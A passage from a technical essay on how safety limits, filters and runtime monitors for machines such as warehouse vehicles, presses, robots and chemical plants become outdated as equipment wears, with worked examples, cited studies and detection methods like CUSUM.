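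Each of the other models has a function that calculates which filter settings the model permits. For example, a brake model might permit any assumed force up to 1.2, and a test record any force up to 1.0. The filter is consistent if all the models permit its settings. When an engineer changes one of the models, a rule calculates new settings that they all permit and writes these into the filter. If no such settings exist, the models contradict each other and somebody has to find out which is wrong. Changes pass only from the models to the filter, so editing the filter can't make the brake model agree with it.

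The controller's network contains no brake force value to check, so Stolz and colleagues judge the controller by its behaviour. They set a minimum for each of several measures and retrain the controller if it falls short. They applied the repairs after every change and looked at which measures would have been useful, rather than fixing the minimums in advance.

The intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter overrules the controller, was a poor guide to performance. It rose for lighter vehicles and those with stronger engines, even though they earned similar or better rewards. A threshold on the median reward identified most of the settings where performance had dropped. But controllers trained by reinforcement learning sometimes find ways to collect reward without doing the task well, so the researchers recommend combining the reward with direct measures of task performance,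 such as how often the vehicle reaches its goal.

In the experiment, the simulator was the only other model in the collection, and it supplied one exact value for each setting. The links among drawings, test records and load specifications, which would be the main attraction for a company, remain untested. The procedure also starts only after a change has been made in one of the models, so the filter does not account for brake wear until somebody measures the braking force and enters it. Some other filters estimate such parameters themselves while the machine runs.

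The measurement will also have an error. If the true braking force is 1.0 and a technician enters 1.1, the filter starts full braking too late, and by the formula above the vehicle hits the obstacle at 30 percent of its speed. The filter therefore needs a margin that the noiseless simulation did not require.

A tool that only passes on known changes would still be useful. When the tower's pressure limit was lowered at Texas City, linked models could have flagged the mismatch with its relief valves the same day. They could not have helped at Richmond, because nobody measured the corroded piece of pipe again after 2002.

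### When the policy no longer fits the machine

An outdated filter allows collisions. Separately, a policy trained on a newer machine gives commands that no longer produce the same movements as in training. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) studied this second problem on its own in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, using simulated robots with no safety filter.

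Each joint of the robot had a health value between 0 and 1 that scaled every command sent to it. A knee with a health of 0.3 received 30 percent of the commanded effort. This wear is harsher than the brake wear in the vehicle experiment, which lowered the maximum braking force but did not weaken gentle braking.

Zhang and colleagues compared three policies. The first trained only on healthy robots. The second trained on robots with weakened joints but had no information about which joints were weak. The third trained on the same weakened robots and also received a health estimate for every joint from a second neural network, which compares the last ten commands with what the robot then did. Nobody can directly measure a joint's true health on a real robot, so the third policy had to use this estimate in the tests too.

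The robots were a two-legged figure confined to a plane (Walker), a four-legged robot (Go2), a two-legged one (Cassie) and a mechanical arm (Panda). In the tests, weakened joints had health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. For the walking robots, the score is the total reward in a run, and for the arm it is the share of attempts that succeed:

| Task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained on weakened robots | Also given health estimates |
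|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training the policy on weakened robots helped far less than telling it which joints were weak. With that information, the policy can shift effort from a weak knee to the other joints instead of having to find one way of moving that suits every combination of faults. A policy given a single health value for the whole robot reached only 82 percent of the full method's performance, compared with 75 percent for a policy given no health value.

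These comparisons measure how much a health estimate helps. They are less informative about how much performance the robots lost to wear, because all the scores come from weakened robots. The loss was clearly large in bad cases. With six to eight of Cassie's twelve joints weakened, the policy trained on healthy robots scored 3.9, while the policy with health estimates scored 40.5. But in about 16 percent of the conditions for Cassie and 18 percent for the arm, the policy with health estimates did no better than the one trained on healthy robots. All the tests were in simulation, and a robot's health usually stayed the same during a run.

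A robot can also score worse without becoming less safe. For example, a robot that stands still because its knees are weak scores badly but harms nobody. A policy that compensates well for weak joints may move the robot fast, and how close the robot then comes to a person depends on whether the filter's numbers are right. Neither experiment tested a health-aware policy with an outdated filter. Such a policy might well brake earlier when the brakes are weak, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

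The policy will probably be of little help when its filter fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach within the safety constraints. It recommends leaving safety entirely to the filter, which simplifies training but means that the policy need not learn caution of its own. In the vehicle experiment, a collision carried a 10-point penalty, but a working filter prevents collisions, so the policies had little or no opportunity to learn from the penalty during training. Before the brakes weakened, the policies had learned to drive among obstacles with a filter that always stopped them in time.

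A safety filter is also harder to correct if it was learned. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a neural network that was trained to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe states for a robot arm, using 20 runs for each task, and then frozen. The researchers point out that ageing of the arm's structure can change how it carries out a command and cause dangerous movements. A network of this kind has no entry for brake force or joint strength that a technician could correct. Somebody has to collect new runs and retrain it, and the researchers describe the choice of data as an open question.

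### Does a learned controller use up the margin?

Engineers sometimes argue that an outdated limit is more dangerous under automatic optimisation, because an optimising controller works right up to the limit. A human operator keeps well away from it, so a slightly wrong limit does no harm for years.

Kern writes in *Advanced process control* that operators tend to keep a process further from its constraints than automatic control does and to adjust it less often, which somewhat reduces output or increases energy use. McBul, an engineer at a chemical company in Oman, describes a "comfort zone" that operators maintain because the process fluctuates. Kern draws on 35 years in the industry but gives no measurements, and he has a commercial interest in the comparison because he sells control software.

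The economic case for automatic control depends on running equipment close to its limits. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, the benefits of model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the process, come directly from its ability to hold a plant at its most profitable constraints. Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control* gives the example of a furnace that heats the feed to a reactor. A hotter feed improves the reaction, but the metal of the furnace tubes sets a maximum temperature. The less the temperature fluctuates, the closer to that maximum the operator can set it.

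As an invented example, suppose the tubes' limit is 600 degrees and the temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. An operator who keeps three standard deviations below the limit aims for 585. If better control reduces the standard deviation to 2 degrees, the operator can aim for 594 and exceed 600 no more often than before. If ageing then lowers the true limit to 590 degrees and the targets don't change, the temperature exceeds it about 16 percent of the time under the old control and about 98 percent under the new.

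Steadier control justified a smaller allowance for fluctuation, but it did not slow the ageing of the metal. The old distance of 15 degrees had covered some ageing by accident. If engineers had included a separate allowance for ageing, as SICK's formula does for weakening brakes, they could have reduced the allowance for fluctuation without changing the one for ageing.

Controllers that involve no learning can also run equipment up to its limits. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) shows that simple controllers of a kind that industry has used for decades can do this with a few logic elements. In the paper's example, oil and gas flow from a well into a separator. The controllers open the feed valve until they reach one of several limits, such as a minimum pressure of 170 bar in the well or the full speed of a compressor. Production is then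 as high as the limits allow.

The same example includes two limits that would age differently. If the compressor wears and moves less gas at full speed, the pressure in the separator rises sooner and a controller reduces the feed, so the production limit adjusts to what the compressor can do. The 170 bar limit is a number somebody entered to protect the reservoir, and it stays the same if the reservoir changes. An optimising controller is dangerous mainly when it relies on fixed limits like this one.

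An optimiser also goes to a limit only if doing so improves its objective. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, used reinforcement learning on a real electric car in a climate chamber to tune how far the heat pump cooled its refrigerant below the condensing temperature. More cooling improves the pump's efficiency at first, but it also raises the pressure, and beyond a certain point the compressor's extra work outweighs the benefit.

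In the first test, the most efficient setting was 14.4 degrees of cooling, and the pressure reached its limit of 1,900 kilopascals only at 21.2 degrees. The learner settled on 14.8. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,100 kilopascals, the pressure didn't reach it until 25.3 degrees, but the learner's final setting barely changed, to 15.3. Before settling there, it tried 18.7 degrees while searching for a more efficient setting, so a machine may come closer to its limit while it is learning than afterwards.

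People can also use up a margin without an optimiser, as the operators at Texas City did when they overfilled the tower at every startup. When automation reduces the fluctuations in a plant, people still decide how to use the room this creates. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) distinguishes how far a plant could shift its targets from how far it will, and leaves the second decision to the people who run production.

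There will be pressure to shift safety margins. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), which studies antibody production, treats a margin as lost performance, since a process that stays far from its constraint is also far from its best operating point. It proposes adjusting the margin to minimise the combined losses from violations and reduced performance. That is reasonable when a violation means a rejected batch of product, but for a safety limit the same calculation would weigh injuries against output.

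The argument therefore holds for controllers, learned or not, whose reward or profit keeps rising as they approach a fixed limit, but not for learned controllers in general. To find out how much of the margin learned controllers use in practice, someone would have to record how close the same plant runs to its limit before and after a learned controller takes over, and keep recording for years as the equipment ages.

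### Learned controllers on real equipment

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed to both keep the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the task on a simulator built from the plant's data.

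*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. For six months, the controller only made recommendations, which operators checked and entered themselves. It then ran the column directly for 35 days in early 2022 without anyone taking over. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. Sakura says it has now worked for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and has cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

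The controller works within fixed rules and doesn't set its own limits. Sakura put the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which stop equipment automatically, remain active, and operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at the plant say that the controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target and that they would like to reach 2 percent. They also recall that operators phoned during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Engineers often choose alarm settings with in mind how people usually run the column, so a controller that runs it differently may reach states that nobody considered.

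A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned controllers jointly run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs them. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, though these are the company's own figures and the evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa connected the controllers to the plant's production control system so that the existing safety functions would still protect the plant.

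In the heat pump experiment, a calibration engineer defines the limits on pressure, temperature and cooling, and the learner finds the best setting inside them. Garg and colleagues restricted the learner's steps with a form of control barrier function for the pressure limit and left two other limits to the car's existing safety software. The learner started from a setting that the engineers assumed was safe, based on past data from the existing heat pump. On an old car, that starting point would need checking as much as the pressure limit.

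In all three cases, a learned controller relies on limits that people supplied, and at both plants these include protections that predate the controller. Four years of trouble-free operation at Yokkaichi is good evidence that the controller copes with changing weather and raw materials, but much weaker evidence that the limits are right, because normal operation may never test them. Neither ENEOS nor Yokogawa describes anyone recalculating the limits as the equipment aged.

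Kern's account of ordinary practice suggests that outdated limits would not be unusual. Production planners, process engineers and operators agree on a plant's limits and pass them to the control system by computer link, written order or word of mouth, and most of these limits rarely change. By contrast, engineers first expected the process models used for automatic control to last indefinitely, then for five years, then for two, and by the time Kern was writing, the industry was trying to update them continuously.

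## How can an outdated limit be detected in service?

The surest way to check whether a press still stops in 0.20 seconds is to stop it and time it. This test interrupts production, so between tests owners rely on signs from normal operation, such as a vehicle that slows less than its model predicts or a motor that draws more power than it used to. These signs are easy to collect but leave more doubt about what has changed.

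### Measuring what the rule assumes

A direct test of the warehouse vehicle is to drive it at 6 metres per second with a full load, brake as hard as possible and measure the stopping distance. The safety filter assumes 3.6 metres, and the protective field allows for 3.96. The load affects the result as much as the brakes do. If the brake force has fallen from 5,000 to 4,000 newtons but a technician tests the vehicle at 800 kilograms instead of 1,000, it still decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. It stops in 3.6 metres, like a new vehicle with a full load, so the test misses the loss of brake force.

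Some presses in the United States must have a brake monitor, a device that checks the brake on every stroke. The federal safety rule, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, requires one where workers feed or remove parts by hand and rely on the press stopping in time, for example behind a light curtain. Its formula for the minimum safety distance is the earlier one without the supplement for reach:

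Ds = 63 inches per second × Ts

where Ts is the stopping time. The speed is again 1,600 millimetres per second. If a light curtain is 400 millimetres from the dies, the press has to stop within 0.25 seconds. A press that took 0.20 seconds when new can therefore lose 0.05 seconds. Once the stopping time has grown so much that 400 millimetres is no longer enough, the monitor must automatically block the next stroke.

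This works well on a press that stops after each stroke, because every stop tests the brake. The monitor can't protect the operator during the stroke in which the brake gets worse, but it prevents the next stroke. Its threshold also has to match the actual position of the light curtain. For presses that start by themselves when the operator's hands leave the sensing field, the Code of Federal Regulations (*29 CFR 1910.217(h)*) requires technicians to adjust the monitor when they certify the installation.

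An employer can sometimes stop relying on the assumption instead of monitoring it. OSHA (1979), the US workplace safety agency, told a manufacturer that automatic presses fed from a coil of metal need no brake monitor if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that the guards around the dies are fixed, or stay locked until the press has stopped. If the brake slows, a worker waits longer for a locked guard to open but still can't reach into a moving press.

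Electricity companies use protective relays to open a circuit breaker when a short circuit, or fault, draws too much current. Engineers set neighbouring relays so that the one nearest the fault acts first, and the right settings depend on how much current a fault would draw. NERC's *PRC-027-1*, a North American reliability standard, lets owners either repeat the study behind the settings at least every six calendar years, or compare present fault currents with a baseline and repeat the study where the difference is 15 percent or more. With a baseline of 8,000 amperes, a new value of 6,800 or 9,200 would require a study. Texas RE's *NSRF* (2024), a presentation by the regional body for Texas, explains that owners who choose the comparison must also complete it within six calendar years, and that they can combine the two options.

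This standard covers changes in the network, not wear. NERC's *2007-06 Comments Received Report* (2015) describes the purpose of the review as keeping relays coordinated when fault current levels change. A new power station nearby can raise the fault current even if no relay has worn. A worn relay leaves the fault current unchanged, so the comparison would not reveal the wear.

Owners of ageing machines could still copy the use of both a measured trigger and a maximum interval between comparisons. The interval matters because the trigger only works when somebody makes the comparison. Under this requirement alone, a network owner who compares once every six years might not discover a change until years after it happened.

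### Proof tests and calibration records

A brake that stops a press thousands of times a day is easy to monitor, but many safety devices do nothing until an emergency. For these, engineers use a proof test, which deliberately triggers the device to find out whether it still works. If a device fails at a constant average rate λ and its failures stay hidden until the next test, the average chance that it is out of order when needed is roughly

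λ × test interval / 2

Suppose a high-level switch like the one at Texas City fails on average once in 20 years. The chance that it has already failed when it is needed is about 2.5 percent if it is tested every year and about 12 percent if it is tested every five years.

A pass or fail test is poor at detecting gradual wear. A shut-off valve that closes in 2 seconds one year and 4 seconds the next passes both times if the test only checks whether it closes. If the technician records the closing time, an engineer can see that it has doubled and check whether the safety rule still allows for it. The technician must also measure the closing time before doing anything else to the valve, because opening and closing a sticking valve a few times can free it, and it will then perform better in the test than it would have in an emergency.

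Calibration technicians deal with the same problem by recording an instrument's reading when they arrive (the as-found reading) and again after any adjustment (the as-left reading). The drift over an interval is the new as-found error minus the previous as-left error. If a technician leaves the vehicle's speed sensor reading 0.01 metres per second too high and finds it 0.09 too low two years later, it has drifted by 0.10. With only the as-left readings, the sensor would look accurate at every visit, however far it drifted in between.

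Engineers can also use as-found records to correct the drift assumption behind a trip point. In the earlier example, the trip point was 5.87 metres per second if the sensor's drift was random and 5.78 if the sensor always drifted towards low readings. If eight similar sensors have all drifted low, random drift is a poor explanation, because eight random drifts would all go the same way less than 1 percent of the time. The engineer should then use 5.78. An inspection of this kind revealed the drift in the Canadian water-level transmitters.

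### Residuals and cumulative sums

Between tests, the machine's ordinary movements can serve as measurements. A residual is the difference between what a model predicts and what a sensor observes. For the warehouse vehicle, the model predicts a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared when the brakes are fully on, after a correction for the load. Suppose that individual stops scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 0.2, because of the floor and the sensor. The residual in standard deviations is then

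r = (5 − measured deceleration) / 0.2

which is positive when the vehicle brakes less than predicted. A brake that has lost 2 percent of its force decelerates at 4.9, so the average residual rises from 0 to 0.5. No single stop can reveal this, because scatter alone often produces a residual larger than 0.5.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that keep going in the same direction:

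S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold H. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the engineer wants to detect, pulls the sum back towards zero while the brake is healthy. If k is 0.25 and the residual averages 0.5, the sum grows by an average of 0.25 per stop, so the alarm sounds after about 20 stops when H is 5.

That division ignores chance. A standard approximation, which assumes independent and normally distributed residuals, puts the average delay at 17 stops and also gives the rate of false alarms:

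| Alarm method | Average stops between false alarms | Average stops to detect a 2 percent loss |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, H = 5 | 140 | 17 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, H = 8 | 740 | 29 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, H = 10 | 2,070 | 37 |
| Any single residual above 3 | 740 | 160 |

A CUSUM with H set to 8 raises false alarms as rarely as the single-reading test but detects the loss more than five times as fast. The single-reading test is quicker to detect a sudden large loss, so it can make sense to run both.

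Real brakes usually wear gradually, so raising the threshold allows little extra wear before the alarm. If the vehicle makes one hard stop a day and loses 0.1 percent of its braking a day, the average residual grows by 0.025 daily. Ignoring scatter, H = 5 gives an alarm after about 30 days, when the brakes have lost 3 percent, and H = 8 gives one after about 35 days, at 3.5 percent. The higher threshold reduces false alarms to about one every two years per vehicle, but an owner of 100 such vehicles would still get one roughly every week. False alarms would be more frequent if the residuals were not independent, for instance because the floor stays damp all winter.

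### Checking the motion against a proved model

A safety proof states its assumptions precisely, so software can check them while the machine runs. ModelPlex is a method for deriving such checks from the proof itself. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a deliberately simple car whose controller can choose any velocity v instantly. The car must keep its position p above zero, and the controller runs at least every T seconds. From the proof, ModelPlex derives the condition

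p + T·v > 0

for each new velocity, along with two bookkeeping conditions. If the car is at 3 metres and T is 0.5 seconds, a velocity of −5 metres per second passes, because the car would still be at 0.5 metres when the controller runs again. A velocity of −7 fails.

This condition checks the controller's decision, so wear on the equipment doesn't affect the result. To detect wear, the software also needs a model monitor, which checks whether the equipment then moved as the model predicts. At −5 metres per second, the simple car should move 0.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If it moves 0.6 metres, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies, even if every decision passed this condition.

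Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a simulated motorway car run by a neural network. Their proof lets the braking force vary but assumes that it never falls below a minimum, so a strict model monitor should in principle detect a brake that has become too weak. They couldn't use a strict monitor because their safety filter acts only where the model holds, and the simulator differed so much from the proved model that the monitor would have switched the filter off in most situations. One mismatch was that the supplied controllers' "brake" command lowered a target speed and could even make a slow car accelerate.

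They therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car is in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. With worn brakes, this check can give a warning too late. Suppose the warehouse vehicle starts braking 4.1 metres from an obstacle, and its rule assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which would stop it with half a metre to spare. If the brakes deliver only 4, the vehicle needs 4.5 metres and can no longer stop in time. The relaxed check still passes for the first 2.5 metres and fails with 1.6 metres left, when the vehicle is moving at 4 metres per second. A strict monitor would detect the weak deceleration almost at once. It would not prevent this collision either, but it could have raised the alarm during an earlier hard stop, when nothing was in the way.

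Strict checks need some tolerance because real measurements never match a model exactly. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured the effect of different tolerances using Autoware, an open-source driving system. He built a monitor by hand on the same principle. He then simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district in a simple simulator and a more detailed one, and applied the monitor to the recordings, which he cut into windows that each ended when the car reached or missed a point on its planned path.

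In no window did the car pass every check and still miss its target. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

| Share of all windows | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Failed a check but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Failed a check and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Excluded because the starting conditions did not hold | 9.4% | 11.2% |

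When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 0.05 metres, the share that failed a check but reached the target rose to 6.6 percent in the simple simulator. Loosening the speed tolerance to 3.2 metres per second also raised it to 4.5 percent, because other checks then failed more often. An engineer therefore has to match the tolerance to the machine's real accuracy, not just loosen it.

At a rate of 1.1 percent, with a new window starting every 50 control steps, or at most 1.5 seconds, an hour of driving would produce at least 26 needless warnings, though they might come in clusters. Ishii did not simulate wear and ran the monitor only on recordings, so his results show how often such a monitor gives needless warnings, but not how soon it would detect a weakening brake.

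### Control effort

A feedback controller compensates for many faults by increasing its commands. Suppose a motor normally runs at 40 percent of its maximum command and loses a fifth of its strength. The controller raises the command to 50 percent, and the machine moves as before. This works until the motor has lost 60 percent of its strength and the command reaches its maximum. Until then, the loss is easier to see in the command than in the movement.

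*Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics* (Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the relationship between control effort and tracking error. For each short period, it calculates the control effort, based on the square of the command, and the tracking error, which is the gap between the target and the measured output. A straight line fitted to 100 seconds of healthy simulated operation explained about 92 percent of the variation in the error. The monitor then measures how far each later period falls from that line, a distance called the residual. A brief departure from the line suggests a disturbance, while a lasting one suggests drift.

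They then added a slowly growing error to the measured output. The tracking error barely changed, but the effort rose steadily. The CUSUM test raised an alarm after about 40 seconds with a mild drift, and promptly with a drift three times as strong. They also report one healthy run without an alarm, which is far too little to estimate the false alarm rate.

The simulated fault was in the sensor reading, so the controller steered the true output away from its target while the measured error stayed small. Effort rose in this simulation, but other sensor faults can lower it. If a pressure sensor on a pump reads too high, for example, the controller slows the pump and effort falls. A monitor should therefore check for both rises and falls in effort.

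The method also needs varied operation. Baldo and colleagues changed the target constantly, because in steady operation the points would cluster together and the line would be hard to determine. Control effort also reflects only the parts that the controller uses. A vehicle's motor current can reveal a worn motor or a dragging wheel, but not a fault in an emergency brake that the vehicle hasn't applied for a month.

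### Worn equipment or a changed process?

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the warehouse vehicle stops more slowly because its brakes are worn, it needs new linings or a lower limit, but new linings won't help if the cause is heavier pallets.

A lasting deviation doesn't prove that equipment has worn, since a change in its workload, such as heavier pallets, can be just as permanent. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in a simulated district heating network, described in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*. Their monitor combines eight quantities, including efficiency, cost and heat demand, into one statistical distance from 35 days of acceptable operation. In one test, the water left the heating station one degree cooler than the controller had requested.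 In two others, customers' demand for heat changed. The distance crossed the same threshold in all three tests.

The threshold should include 95 percent of normal 12-hour periods, so even a healthy network would exceed it about once every ten days. To avoid reacting to chance, the researchers let the controller adapt only after violations had persisted for three days. That delay may be acceptable for an inefficient heating network but not for a weak brake. In the test with the cooler water, the adaptation restored acceptable performance and cleared the alarm while the one-degree error remained, so a cleared alarm does not prove that the fault has been repaired.

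Additional measurements can separate the causes of an observed change. *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants* (Eydam, Furtner and colleagues, 2025) defines process drift as an unacceptable, unforeseen departure of critical process values from their desired operating point. It defines equipment drift as an unacceptable, unforeseen change in how a measuring or control device works. The paper's method assigns each known cause a direction in a space of measurements, then splits an observed change into components along those directions.

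In the vehicle, weak brakes reduce deceleration but not acceleration, whereas a heavier load reduces both by the same percentage. If deceleration has fallen by 30 percent and acceleration by 10 percent, the load accounts for about 10 points of the lost deceleration and the brakes for the other 20. Because the two effects multiply, this means the brakes have lost about 22 percent of their force. The two causes could not be separated using deceleration alone, and if a slippery floor might also be to blame, even both measurements are not enough. In general, separating n causes takes at least n measurements that respond to them in different ways.

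Eydam and colleagues tried this on a control valve in a working chemical plant. They considered four possible changes: gas bubbles or solids that disturbed the flow measurement, and a rise or fall in the liquid's density. They could not tell all four apart from density and temperature readings alone, so they added two diagnostic signals from the device, its measurement gain and signal-to-noise ratio. In the plant's data, they identified gas bubbles, reduced density and combinations of the two.

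Eydam and colleagues count the bubbles as equipment drift because they make the measurement inaccurate, even though no part has worn. The label therefore shows which reading to distrust rather than which part to replace. The method works only if engineers know the possible causes in advance, the causes are independent, and the plant runs steadily, which most chemical plants do not. Their paper reports neither detection delays nor error rates.

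### Does the filter's intervention rate give a warning?

A safety filter's intervention rate is easy to record and might reveal ageing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, lists frequent filter activation among the possible signs of shrinking safety margins, along with repeated replanning and longer task times. The survey gives no figures to support this. In the simulations by Stolz and colleagues, more interventions sometimes accompanied equal or better performance.

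The intervention rate is also probably a weak sign of worn brakes. An outdated filter still starts to intervene at the same point on the way to an obstacle, so wear raises the rate only if the filter commands more braking than the brakes can deliver and has to intervene for longer.

Busier aisles or a retrained controller can also change the number of interventions, which can easily hide the effect of wear. Random variation can hide it too. If a vehicle averages 40 independent interventions a week, the weekly count typically varies by about 6 in either direction, so a 10 percent increase, or 4 more a week, would be hard to see for several weeks.

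The vehicle's response during each intervention is more informative than the number of interventions. When the filter demands full braking, the vehicle performs the same manoeuvre as in a brake test, but under real conditions. If the software records the load and the demanded and achieved deceleration, each such intervention supplies one residual for the CUSUM test. More frequent interventions then provide more measurements of the brakes.

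### What a monitor must specify

A monitor protects nobody if its alarm comes after the last moment to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers write down five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the alarm. For three of the examples above, the technical entries could look like this, with invented values for the vehicle:

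| | Press brake | Relay settings | Vehicle brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The press stops before a hand reaches the dies | Fault currents are close to those in the last study | The brakes have lost at most 9 percent |
| Signal | Stopping time or distance on every stroke | Present fault current against a baseline | Deceleration at every hard stop |
| Threshold | The safety distance is no longer sufficient | A difference of 15 percent | CUSUM above 8 |
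| Response | Block the press | Repeat the study | Test the brakes, then repair them or lower the speed |
| Deadline | Before the next stroke | Within the six-year interval | 55 days after the alarm |

With a hard stop every day, the alarm comes when the brakes have lost 3.5 percent. At 0.1 percent a day, the remaining margin of 5.5 percent lasts 55 days. If wear then doubles in speed, the margin lasts only about 27 days, so a careful owner would base the deadline on the fastest plausible wear.

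The deadline also depends on how often the vehicle brakes hard. With one hard stop a week, the same calculation gives an alarm after about 11 weeks. By then the brakes have lost 7.7 percent, and only 13 days remain. Oil that leaks onto the linings overnight leaves no time for a trend to develop, so the vehicle needs a short brake test before each shift to catch that kind of failure.

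## Why can slow wear go unnoticed?

A monitor can detect wear only after the wear has changed some measurement by more than its normal scatter, and slow wear may not do this until the safety margin is gone. There may be too little wear at first to estimate its rate, or the change may be too small to trigger an alarm. A feedback controller can also hide the wear by compensating for lost performance, and the sensor that should reveal the loss can drift. Owners can address all of these problems, but the remedies reduce production, cost money or cause needless alarms, and one of them adds wear.

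### Safe operation and the rate of wear

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, argues that a machine cannot learn from safe operation how fast it wears. Nociception is the sensing of bodily damage that underlies pain. In his model, every machine or body has an integrity M, which falls with each piece of work:

next M = M − d / κ

Here d is the wear that the work would cause in a standard unit, and κ is the wear resistance of this particular unit. The model assumes that κ differs between units, stays fixed for the unit's life, and can't be observed directly. It also assumes that lost integrity never returns.

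The proof is short. Suppose two units with resistances κ₁ and κ₂ do the same work, which adds up to a total standard wear of D. Their integrities then differ by approximately

(1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × D

When the units are new, D is zero and nothing distinguishes them. The difference grows only as D grows, so a measurement can tell them apart only after some damage has occurred.

How much damage occurs before faster wear is detected depends on the accuracy of the measurement. Suppose a brake lining can safely lose 6 millimetres, and that ordinary linings lose 1 millimetre a year while a soft batch loses 2. An owner who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing a soft lining needs the difference in wear between soft and ordinary linings to reach about 2.9 times the measurement's standard error. With a gauge whose error is 0.1 millimetres, this takes about 15 weeks,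 during which a soft lining loses 0.6 millimetres. With an indirect signal whose error is equivalent to 1 millimetre, it takes 2.9 years, and a soft lining has by then lost 5.9 of its 6 millimetres.

Under the proposition, gaining this knowledge therefore requires some sacrifice, but a good gauge keeps it small. Maass's simulations support this reading. His main example is a floor layer's knee, where cartilage wears faster in some people than in others. Across 3,000 simulated knees, everything the simulated worker could feel explained at most 4 percent of the variation in wear resistance, while the actual state of the tissue explained 87 to 97 percent. Maass acknowledges that a finer signal would make it possible to estimate the resistance.

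Physical inspection is therefore the most direct remedy, but someone has to stop the machine, open it up and measure it, and the measurements cover only the places the inspector checked. Richmond's regular measuring points did not include the piece of pipe that ruptured.

Inspection is less useful for sudden failures that have no visible warning signs. Suppose one type of brake hose bursts with a probability of 1 percent a year and another with 3 percent. Maass derives a bound that implies that, for any test based on watching a single hose for ten years, the probabilities of misidentifying each type add up to at least 0.8, compared with 1 for a coin toss. Records from 100 vehicles over the same ten years would show about 10 bursts for one type and 30 for the other, which is enough to identify the type but not the hose that will burst next.

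### A pain signal for machines

Since the simulated worker can't learn its own wear resistance, Maass gives it a signal resembling pain. The signal for each activity increases with the load on the joint and with the wear the joint already has. The worker then chooses the best-paid mix of activities whose total pain stays below a fixed ceiling. The pain stops when the work stops, so the worker also remembers how much each activity hurt. Without this memory, it soon returns to the harmful activity because that activity no longer seems painful.

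Maass compared several ways of working on the same 2,000 simulated knees:

| How the floor layer works | Age at which the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| At full effort, without the signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| With the signal but no lasting memory | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| With the signal and the memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Sparing the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and memory, 69 percent of the workers gained years and none lost any. Workers who spared their knees from the start lasted even longer without feeling anything, but they had to know in advance which work was gentlest. When Maass added a work rule that limited kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened the average working life by a year. He concludes that a body doesn't need to sense its own wear where such a rule limits exposure.

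For a machine with a safety rule, this is a reason to set a cautious fixed limit. The pain ceiling is also a fixed number, which Maass took from published data on the stress at which cartilage begins to fail. But worn tissue hurts more under the same load, so the ceiling permits less work as the joint wears, even though the number stays the same.

Memory didn't always help. A simulated care robot that lifts patients stayed in certified service for 323 months with the signal and 51 months without it, but adding memory shortened the 323 months by 34. The robot didn't need memory because it could use its motors to calculate directly how much wear each activity caused.

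### Drift below the alarm threshold

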